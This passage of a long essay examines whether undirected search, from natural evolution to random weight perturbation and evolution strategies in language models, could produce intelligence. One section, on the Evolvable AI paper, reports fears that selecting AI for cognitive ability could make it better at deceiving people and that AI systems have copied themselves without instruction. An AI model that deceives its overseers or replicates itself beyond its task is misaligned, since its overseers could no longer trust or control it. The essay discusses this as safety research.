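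Many of these figures apply only to natural selection, though they are often used against undirected search in general. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that such a search might be worthwhile if each round of testing uses few enough resources. At 25 years per human generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but a computer running one generation per second would finish them in less than 13 minutes. A program doesn't need 768 generations either, because it can replace the whole population with copies of the best candidate in one step. It can also store a good candidate so that it isn't lost by chance. Both methods change only which mutations are kept, and the mutations themselves are still undirected.

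### Information added per generation

Another way to measure evolution's speed is to count the information selection adds. Picking one of *k* equally likely possibilities supplies log₂ *k* bits. Suppose that organisms reproduce by copying themselves, without sex, that half the young in each generation survive to breed, and that survival depends only on genes. Selection then supplies at most one bit per generation, because after *t* generations the survivors belong to the best 1 in 2^t of the original lineages.

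The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits since then, or 30 kilobytes, about the size of a small picture on a web page. If this estimate were right, the step from an ape's brain to a human one would have required very little new design.

Sex greatly weakens the limit. Shulman and Bostrom cite upper bounds that the physicist David MacKay calculated with and without sex, in a simple model where each gene adds separately to fitness. For example, suppose each animal carries 10,000 genes, on average half of them in the better version, and sex shuffles the genes freely. The number of better versions per animal then varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. If only the half of the animals with the highest counts breed, their offspring average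 about 5,040. Shuffling keeps the variation nearly as wide as before, so the next generation gains about 40 more. The gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of genes. Without shuffling, the best existing combinations take over within a few generations, and further gains depend on new mutations.

So 30 kilobytes isn't a firm ceiling on what human evolution added. The real rate is hard to estimate, since many animals die for reasons unrelated to their genes and the effects of genes don't simply add up. In a computer search that copies candidates without recombining them, even selection harsh enough to keep just the best one in a million raises the limit from one bit per generation to only about 20.

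### The cost of repeating evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons, assuming that testing an animal's intelligence means simulating its brain. They took 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes from about one arithmetic operation per second in very abstract models to about 10^10 in very detailed ones. They calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. (Their own figures multiply out to a low end nearer 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Another century of growth at the recent rate would have multiplied that by about 10^15, which still isn't enough.

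The true requirement could be far lower. Much of natural selection acted on things an AI researcher doesn't need, such as the chemistry of cells and the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also often selected against intelligence, because it uses energy and slows maturation. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could plausibly save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for choosing between 5, 10 and 25. Their count also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which the real world provided for evolution. They expected a simple artificial environment to be enough, which is plausible but untested at this scale.

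In a 2020 report, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used a similar count to help estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform society. The estimate drew on several "biological anchors", meaning comparisons with living things, and evolution was the one that required the most computation. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* describes this anchor as the total computation in all animals from the first ones with neurons to modern humans, about 10^41 operations. That is a billion billion times the roughly 10^23 operations it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

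Cotra's forecast put its central date for human-level AI in the 2050s, which Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls no longer plausible. The error came mainly from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra expected the computation needed for a given result to fall slowly, but better methods made each operation about three times as useful every year. Combined with larger computers, this increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the earlier forecasts. The evolution anchor did not cause the error, since Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one removes every anchor except a comparison with a single human brain.

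*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) also criticizes the anchor itself. It points out that over 90 percent of the computation took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and argues that this computation has no bearing on how humans evolved. This is a good reason to think that 10^41 greatly overestimates the useful computation, but it is a weaker objection to 10^41 as an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt checked the bound using the energy that Earth has received from the Sun. They converted this energy into computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, and got limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, close to Cotra's figure. These limits concern how much computation animals could have done, and don't establish how much of it a search for intelligence would have to repeat.

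According to the figures Alexander reports, the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach the evolution anchor of 10^41 operations 32 years after GPT-3, in about 2052. But much of this growth came from companies spending more each year, and spending can't keep multiplying for three decades. The faster 10.7-fold figure doesn't apply here because it includes better ways of training networks by gradient descent, which wouldn't speed up a rerun of evolution.

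Nobody has attempted such a rerun, so the premise about how much computation it would take is untested. The AI industry has progressed by using gradient descent, with far fewer than 10^41 operations. That progress is good evidence for Chalmers's broad conclusion but provides little evidence about undirected search.

### Whether Earth was lucky

All these estimates assume that simulating a single Earth is enough. Shulman and Bostrom question this assumption by comparing two possibilities. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, it appears on most planets with life, through a smooth series of small improvements. If it is hard, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because the planets where it didn't have no one to observe them. Because of this observation selection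 effect, human existence alone may not distinguish the two cases. If intelligence is hard to evolve, someone repeating evolution on a computer might have to simulate 10^1000 planets to get one success.

Whether human existence is evidence that undirected search can produce intelligence depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Suppose a fair coin toss decides how many people will exist, each in a numbered room. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. One of them learns that their room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's existence is itself evidence for possibilities with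 more people. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before the person learns their room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then exist. Starting from even odds, it makes this hypothesis about 10^1000 times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view. But the assumption is a weak basis for a claim about AI. It would outweigh almost any evidence from biology, and it makes people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave the idea any chance beforehand.

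Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence has to come from facts that observers were not bound to find. Every civilization must have intelligent ancestors, but intelligence need not also evolve on other branches of the tree of life, as it did on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, complex behaviour and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from the human one about 300 million years ago, make tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants also evolved intelligence separately from humans. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's intelligence did not require extraordinary luck.

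Convergent evolution leaves several gaps in the argument:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. If neurons were extremely improbable, every branch shares that one piece of luck.
- They also share the planet, including its geology and its place in the Solar System.
- An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't develop into human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't develop into a scientist.
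- No other line reached the human level. Humans may have prevented it by occupying that niche and driving their nearest relatives extinct, but the last step could also have been a hard one.

The timing of evolution on Earth suggests that intelligence required few hard steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the whole time for which Earth can support life. If *n* such steps must occur in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within the habitable period t₀, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore (t/t₀)^n. Earth has used about 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80 percent. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 percent, of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20 steps it would be about 1 percent, and with a hundred it would be about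 two in ten billion. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since humans and chimpanzees separated.

This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. One early step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would still fit the timing. A possible example is the origin of the complex cell from which animals and plants descend, which was probably very unlike a small mutation. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the most likely origin as a union between a bacterium and a host from the archaea, another group of microbes.

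How much this luck matters for AI depends on whether programmers would have to find the same thing again. They don't need a well-placed planet or an evolved cell, because they start with computers. But if the luck lay in how early neurons worked, a simulation might lack some crucial feature without anyone knowing. Luck there seems less likely to me than luck in the origin of life, but the evidence can't rule it out. In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that selection effects and complexity cast enough doubt on the evolutionary argument to give it "a secondary role", behind the argument that people could copy a human brain.

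### Evolution's inefficiency as an argument for foresight

Yudkowsky draws almost the opposite lesson from evolution. He argues that it shows how badly a search without foresight performs, and that any process with foresight should beat it. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection has to establish the parts one at a time, and each must be useful when it arrives. People can make a part now because they plan to add another later. They can also learn from a single test and, as Turing pointed out, trace a fault to its source.

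The comparison is fair for problems that people understand. But foresight depends on predicting what a change will do, and several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that evolutionary methods may do better where the relevant knowledge is missing. Evolution's success also does not show that human engineers will find it easy to create intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs separate evidence. If we had enough of that confidence, we would not need the appeal to evolution, because we would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

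A computer search can avoid some of evolution's waste while still drawing its mutations blindly. It can select directly for reasoning ability, set tests that get gradually harder, and copy a good candidate at once. Other waste comes from the blindness itself. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Avoiding this waste requires a generator that takes account of past results, which makes the search partly directed. How much of the possible saving comes from avoiding each kind of waste is unknown, and it matters a great deal for the premise about the resources a search needs.

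### Selection by breeders and by an environment

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, a paper on what might happen if AI systems began to evolve. In the paper's "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In its "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and systems that copy themselves and persist become more common.

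Human intelligence evolved in an ecosystem, but nearly all evolutionary search in AI works like breeding, by selecting candidates with a test. Breeding can aim at intelligence, but it selects only for what the test measures, and nobody has a complete test for general intelligence. An ecosystem needs no test, but it favours whatever spreads, by any means. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts the paper's example of Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves, followed by resistant hosts and then parasites of the parasites. In Avida, a later system that rewarded programs for logic tasks, contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.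 These worlds produced inventive ways of surviving but nothing close to general intelligence, so competition alone evidently doesn't guarantee it, at least in worlds that small.

The paper's main concern is safety. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk and calmness, which don't help the animals escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the researchers fear that breeding AI for greater cognitive ability will instead make it better at deceiving people. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they overstate how near the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he classes current methods as "domesticated" evolution, since people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour,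 so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, which could lead to an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful but say that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has crossed from one kind of evolution to the other.

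Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve much faster than animals did, because an AI system could pass on what it had learned during its lifetime, copy working code from elsewhere, and improve itself by design without waiting for a lucky mutation. Such evolution would still depend on selection, but its speed would come largely from these directed changes, so it would be poor evidence that random changes are enough.

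## Random changes to a neural network's weights

Researchers can test undirected search more directly on a neural network than by rerunning evolution. A computer can add random noise to all of the network's weights within seconds, a technique called weight perturbation, and then score the result on a benchmark.

Researchers long thought it hopeless to find a large network's weights by guessing. Suppose a network has a billion weights, each weight needs only the right sign, and only one combination of signs works. A guess then succeeds with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000,000, so the average number of trials needed has about 301 million digits. In reality many combinations would work, but *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) still calls the chance of guessing something like ChatGPT from scratch astronomically small. It also notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio solved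 some benchmark problems by random guessing in 2001. They concluded that the problems were too easy and that guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm".

Randomly changing the weights of a network that already works is a different problem, because the search starts from good weights. Most researchers still expected it to fail on language models because these models have so many weights. Earlier searches of this kind tested 10,000 or more random changes per step on networks with at most a few million weights, whereas language models have billions.

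### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, improve a network by averaging many random changes. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version. Starting from weights θ, each round has four steps:

1. The computer draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, from a standard bell curve, with one number for every weight.
2. For each list, it adds σεₙ to the weights, where σ sets the size of the noise. It lets the perturbed network attempt some tasks and records the reward Rₙ.
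3. It rescales the rewards to Zₙ = (Rₙ − average) / (standard deviation), so that better-than-average networks get positive scores and the others negative ones.
4. It changes the weights to θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, where α sets the step size, and begins the next round there.

If two perturbations receive rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, their rescaled scores are +1 and −1. The weights then move towards the better perturbation and away from the worse one.

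Evolution strategies choose the random noise for each trial without using the results of earlier noise, then use the scores to set the direction in which the weights move. Random mutation with selection keeps only the best-scoring version, whereas evolution strategies also use the low-scoring trials. With enough trials, the average update approaches the gradient of a smoothed version of the reward. The method therefore falls between random mutation and gradient descent, though each trial still provides only one number, its score.

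Qiu and colleagues applied evolution strategies to language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 perturbations per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. In both, the model chooses the words of its answers partly at random, and gradient descent makes the words of well-rewarded answers more likely. Evolution strategies apply the randomness to the weights instead.

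Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models. They raised the score of a 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5 percent. Their average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. In most cases, they also matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training evaluations.

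The size of this lead is uncertain because the reinforcement-learning scores vary so much between papers. On the smallest Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues got at most 0.5 percent from PPO and GRPO and 14.4 percent from evolution strategies, while Gan and Isola got 14.8 percent from PPO and 14.9 percent from evolution strategies on the same task. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model from Meta, by contrast, GRPO reached about 50 percent for Qiu and colleagues but produced no improvement for Gan and Isola. The scores for evolution strategies differ by at most seven percentage points on every model the two papers share. The method evidently works, and it seems to need less tuning than PPO or GRPO.

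### Why thirty trials can be enough

A simple calculation shows why a population of 30 might be enough to find a direction among billions, though it seems far too small. Suppose the reward rises at a steady rate in one direction, and let *d* be the number of weights and *N* the number of trials. If the useful part of an average step has length 1, the step also has a random part of about 1/√*N* in each of the other directions, and together these come to about √(*d*/*N*). With a billion weights and 30 trials, that is about 5,800, so the network moves thousands of times further in random directions than in the useful one.

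Sideways movement does no harm if it doesn't affect the reward. Useful movement also adds up from one round to the next, while sideways movement partly cancels out. If *k* directions affect the reward, only sideways movement within those directions can do damage, and it comes to about √(k/N). The population therefore has to be reasonably large compared with *k*, the effective dimension, but the total number of weights doesn't matter.

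Qiu and colleagues mention low effective dimension only as a possible explanation, but independent evidence supports it. Gan and Isola cite work showing that fine-tuning often succeeds even when it can change the weights only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. They also cite a 2026 result in which a model learned a mathematical reasoning task by adjusting 13 numbers. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, took the best-scoring perturbations for 25 combinations of model and task and repeatedly split each set into two halves. The two halves varied along some of the same few directions more than chance would explain in all 25 combinations, but they also shared a single average direction in only 10.

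Fewer than thirty random changes per round can also be enough. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested changes in opposite pairs, adding noise to the weights for one member and subtracting the same noise for the other. When each answer is simply right or wrong, both members often get the same number right, and the pair gives no information. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and 16 questions per trial, this happened 19 percent of the time, so two pairs would both be useless in only about 4 percent of rounds. Training with two pairs still collapsed, because of the step that rescales the scores. With two pairs, the rescaled scores always have the same size, so a lucky difference of one question moves the weights as far as a large difference does. Without rescaling, two pairs were enough to improve the models with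 1.5 and 7 billion weights on school maths problems. The model with half a billion weights stopped collapsing but didn't improve.

### How common good changes are

Evolution strategies take many small steps. Gan and Isola asked what a single random step can do. They define the solution density around a network with weights θ as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where *s* is the score on a task, *m* is the required improvement, and ε is bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation for every weight (0.005 in these experiments). Solution density is the hit rate of a blind search that starts from a trained network.

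Gan and Isola measured the share of randomly perturbed networks that performed at least as well as the original, using Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The share rose steadily with model size. With 500 perturbed networks, it rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown. About half of all perturbations would pass if noise had only slight effects that were as likely to help as to harm, so a share of 60 percent is less remarkable than it sounds. But the share also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5 percent, which is harder to explain by tolerance of noise alone.

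Most of the improved networks were specialists. The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to make the network worse at others. To measure this specialisation, Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbed networks on each of seven tasks, including maths, programming and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. A result near 0 would mean that the same networks did well at every task, and a result near 1 would mean that success at one task did not predict success at another. Larger models had higher results.

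A much smaller experiment suggests what makes good changes common. Gan and Isola tested 1,000 random changes to the weights of a simple network meant to continue curves, looking for changes that made it continue a straight line well. When the network was untrained, none came close. After it was trained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changed networks continued the curve in many different ways, and some continued the line correctly. After training on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes couldn't improve it. Varied training seems to let a random change to the weights have a large effect that still makes sense, as evolution did for changes to the dachshund's genome.

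### Guess, keep the best, and vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes N random perturbations of a model, usually 5,000, using noise of three different sizes. It scores each perturbed model on 200 training examples and keeps the best K, usually 50. For a new question, it runs all 50 models and takes their most common answer. The perturbations don't depend on each other, so the whole search can run in parallel. On a cluster of 200 Nvidia GH200 chips, a search with 2,000 perturbations took 3.2 minutes and raised an OLMo model's accuracy on Countdown from about 65 to 70 percent.

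With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most of the tests. However, PPO and GRPO answered each question once, while RandOpt answered it 50 times. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues report the best single guess's score without voting, which lets readers separate the effects of guessing and voting. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved.

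| Model (billions of weights) | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | Best single guess | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 9.1 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 3 (7) | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
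| Llama 3.1 (8) | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

The best of thousands of random changes to the Llama model's weights did no better than the original model. The entire 53-point gain came from taking a vote among 50 perturbed models. Evolution strategies reached almost the same score with a single model.

When the other methods also get 50 votes, RandOpt loses most of its advantage. In Gan and Isola's full results for six models and seven tasks, evolution strategies with voting beat RandOpt in 26 of the 42 combinations, lost in 15 and tied in one. Voting also raised PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to about 79 percent in one Countdown run with the OLMo model, and the gaps between the methods shrank as training went on.

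Voting takes a lot of computation because all 50 models have to answer every question. It also needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among 50 essays. Gan and Isola reduced the computation by training one model on answers from the best 50. On GSM8K, this raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 58.8 to 74.9 percent, close to the full vote's 76.4 percent. The training took about 2 percent as much computation as the search, but it relied on gradient descent.

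RandOpt also has limits that voting doesn't explain. It scored close to zero on networks without pretraining, whatever their size. It didn't improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion weights, and it helped the smallest Qwen model only a little. On Countdown, gains grew quickly from about 1.5 billion weights, then shrank as the original models got better. Gains also levelled off as the number of guesses grew. Gan and Isola suggest that further improvement may require searching farther from the trained weights, where good solutions could again be very rare.

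Much of the improvement also had little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, the strict scoring program accepted an answer only if it came after a particular marker. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of RandOpt's final score of 86.7 percent for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. (Another 0.7 percent of questions went from right to wrong.) So about 60 percent of the gain came from better formatting. Some of GRPO's gain did too, so the problem isn't specific to random search, but it makes the benchmark scores a poor measure of new ability.

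### Getting the same gains without touching the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, confirmed that RandOpt works and then removed parts of it to see what mattered. Perturbing just one of the OLMo model's layers gave much of the improvement on Countdown. Within the first layer, perturbing any single component gave at least 85 percent of that improvement.

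Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and randomly altered the model's output instead. At each step, a language model scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and usually picks the one with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number for each vocabulary item and added it to that item's score at every step, which gave each version of the model a slight, permanent preference for some words over others. They kept the versions that did best on a few examples and combined their answers by vote, as RandOpt does. The OLMo model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent. Perturbing the weights gave 74.7 percent with the same number of guesses and 80.7 percent with five times as many. In a broader comparison using Gan and Isola's original procedure, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22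 of 28 cases, and each did better in three of the others.

A fixed preference for certain words adds no computation inside the network, so it can't give a model a new way of reasoning. At most it can change how the model starts its answers, and some openings happen to lead to correct solutions more often.

Even the search for good preferences was often unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues let the unmodified OLMo model answer each question many times, with the usual random variation in wording, and took the most common answer. It solved 92.1 percent of Countdown problems this way, compared with 91.7 percent for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8 percent for the same kind of vote. The two teams' settings differ somewhat, but the 25-point gap suggests the original comparison greatly understated what simple voting can do. Choosing the best perturbations still helped weaker models, because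 it kept unreliable versions of the model out of the vote.

These experiments show that the gains don't depend on special weights near the trained ones, though Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that such weights exist. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain why such weights might exist. They used gradient descent to find the best fixed list of numbers to add to a model's internal signals at each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, adding these numbers raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent. A standard fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many adjustable numbers did no better. Because the added numbers are the same for every question, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the original network.

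The push doesn't have to be exact. Gröger and colleagues trained pushes for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, and then changed their size or direction. The models typically kept at least 90 percent of the gain when the push was between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, or up to 34 degrees off its trained direction. A push turned by 34 degrees still has 83 percent of its size in the original direction, which is close to the 80 percent lower limit found by shrinking it. The sideways part therefore seems to do little harm, as the low-dimension account predicts.

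On this view, a random perturbation helps when it happens to push the network in about the right way. Gröger and colleagues tested the idea with 300 random weight perturbations per search. For the behaviours with the narrowest range of acceptable pushes, the search never found an improvement that held up on new questions. For those with the widest range, it did so in 17 percent of cases. On GSM8K, the search succeeded in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 best perturbations still helped on new questions. Good perturbations are far more common than people would have expected in 2001, but they are still rare for many models and tasks.

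### Looking for one strong model

Several researchers have tried to get RandOpt's gains in a single model, without voting, but guessing alone does badly at this. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) fitted the size of the noise to each part of the network. This method needed a third as many guesses as ordinary RandOpt on Countdown and at most a twelfth as many on GSM8K. But the best of 3,000 such guesses for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model solved only 16 percent of Countdown problems, while evolution strategies with the same budget solved 36 percent. Both methods learn only from scores, but evolution strategies start each round from an improved model, while RandOpt always starts from the original one, so the gap directly measures what cumulative search adds.

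Zhang and colleagues combined the good guesses into a single model instead of choosing among them. Plain averaging tends to fail because the guesses point in nearly unrelated directions and cancel out. So the researchers computed a provisional average, then gave more influence to the guesses that agreed with it. They accepted the result only if it also helped on held-out examples, then repeated the search around the new weights. With a tenth of RandOpt's guesses, this improved the original models by 8.1 points on average, more than half of what RandOpt gains with 50 votes. The Llama model's score on Countdown rose from 10.8 to 42.3 percent.

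In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) limited the search to 64 random directions and used a statistical model of earlier scores to choose each new trial. With 200 trials, this matched or beat the best of 1,000 random guesses in most of their tests, though when it won, the margin was usually only a point or two.

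Their results also show that an effective search can find models whose higher selection scores don't carry over to new questions. In one run on GSM8K, the score on the 200 examples used for selection rose to 88 percent, but the last eight points brought no improvement on new questions because the top candidates had been lucky with those 200 examples. On MATH-500, where there was little real improvement to find, the guided search got the highest selection scores but produced models slightly worse than the original.

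One of ten guided runs on Countdown found a model that solved 34 percent of the problems, compared with an average of 20 percent. The improvement was real, since it held up on new questions. A later search of the same set of directions didn't find the model again. Saving the weights is an easy way to keep a lucky find like this, but repeating the search may not produce another.

### Training on random rewards

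Reinforcement learning can also improve a model by accident. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so it seems that the model can't be learning anything from them.

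Gan and Isola offer a partial explanation for why training on random rewards can help. On some tasks, most random changes to a large model's weights improve its score. Training on random rewards changes the weights in a more or less arbitrary direction, which may well be enough to improve the score.

That can't be the full explanation, because the same training did little for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to GRPO's limit on how much one update can change the probability of a word. On balance, this limit favours what the model already tends to do, so random rewards strengthened its existing habits. One useful habit of the Qwen model was working through maths problems by writing code, which it did more often after training. When the researchers switched the limit off, the reliable gains disappeared.

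Later in 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues found another likely cause. The Qwen model could often complete a MATH-500 question word for word from its first part, which suggests that the questions were in its training data. It couldn't do this with questions published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, correct rewards improved its results but random ones did not. So the gains from random rewards probably came from remembered answers and existing habits, and are poor evidence that a model can learn from noise.

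### New abilities or existing ones

All these results could mean that random search discovers abilities the network didn't have, or that it selects from abilities that gradient descent had already put within reach.

For RandOpt, the evidence strongly favours selection. The method fails without pretraining, and a fixed preference for certain words gives similar gains. Gröger and colleagues also tried their constant push at 15 points during an OLMo model's pretraining, and found that it worked only once pretraining had built the ability a task needed. After the model had read 9 billion words and word fragments, the push could already raise accuracy at classifying texts from 57 to 86 percent. For science questions, it did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had read more than 105 billion.

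Noise might also help by undoing training that had hidden some of a model's abilities. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, because RandOpt improved an OLMo model whose public training record includes no such training.

The evidence that training adds new abilities is stronger for evolution strategies, which can move further from the starting weights. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, let models answer each problem many times and counted the problems they never solved. Evolution strategies reduced that number, while reinforcement learning increased it. On a set of olympiad problems, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained with evolution strategies solved 56 problems that the original had got wrong and failed 15 that it had got right. With reinforcement learning, the corresponding figures were 33 and 49.

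This shows that evolution strategies do more than make a model repeat its most common answers, but not that the newly solved problems were beyond the original model. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 77 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training raised its success rate to one in 20, the problem would look newly solvable, even though the original model could occasionally solve it.

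Where the ability came from matters less to someone who only wants a better model, since a jump from 11 to 60 percent on Countdown is a practical advance either way. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because selection can't keep producing gains once it has found the best of what pretraining supplied. A clearer test would use a skill that no amount of pretraining on existing text could provide, such as an arbitrary code that replaces each letter with another. There are about 4 × 10^26 such codes for 26 letters, so guessing a whole code at once would almost certainly fail. But a search scored on the number of correct letters could build up the code gradually. If evolution strategies did this in a model that had never seen the code, they would have taught it something new.

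## Searching for better programs and learning methods

A small random change to a network's weights usually has little effect, but changing a program's code at random usually breaks the program. Suppose a program that adds up a bill contains the line "total = total + price". Changing a random letter on the right-hand side usually produces a name the program doesn't recognize, so it stops with an error. Changing a letter on the left stores the result under a new name, so the total never grows. If the plus sign becomes a minus sign, the program still runs, but it subtracts each price instead of adding it.

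Programs tolerate random changes better when each change affects a whole instruction. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2014) copied, deleted and swapped random instructions in 22 programs. Over 30 percent of the changes made no difference that the programs' tests could detect. But harmless changes aren't improvements, and if 30 percent of changes are harmless, only about one program in 400 still works after five changes in a row. Many useful changes also need several edits at once. For example, adding an input to a function means changing every line that uses the function, and the program fails its tests until all those edits are made. Silva's coupling width measures this difficulty.

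In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy asked why nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human help, even though people had used evolutionary methods on many problems. He considered several explanations and concluded that the main obstacle to evolving software from scratch was the amount of computation required. Searches have done much better when people gave them suitable parts and a framework to fill in, so any assessment of those successes should account for how much the designers supplied.

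### Evolving a learning method from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to find learning methods by blind mutation while building in as little as possible. Each candidate consisted of three short functions. One set up the memory, one made a prediction from an input, and one changed the memory after the correct answer arrived. The instructions came from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations, such as adding two vectors or drawing a random number, with no ready-made gradients or network layers.

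The search started with empty programs. At each step it took a few programs at random, copied the one with the best score, made a random change to the copy and discarded the oldest program. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or fill a whole function with random instructions, and it was chosen without regard to whether it would make the code more useful.

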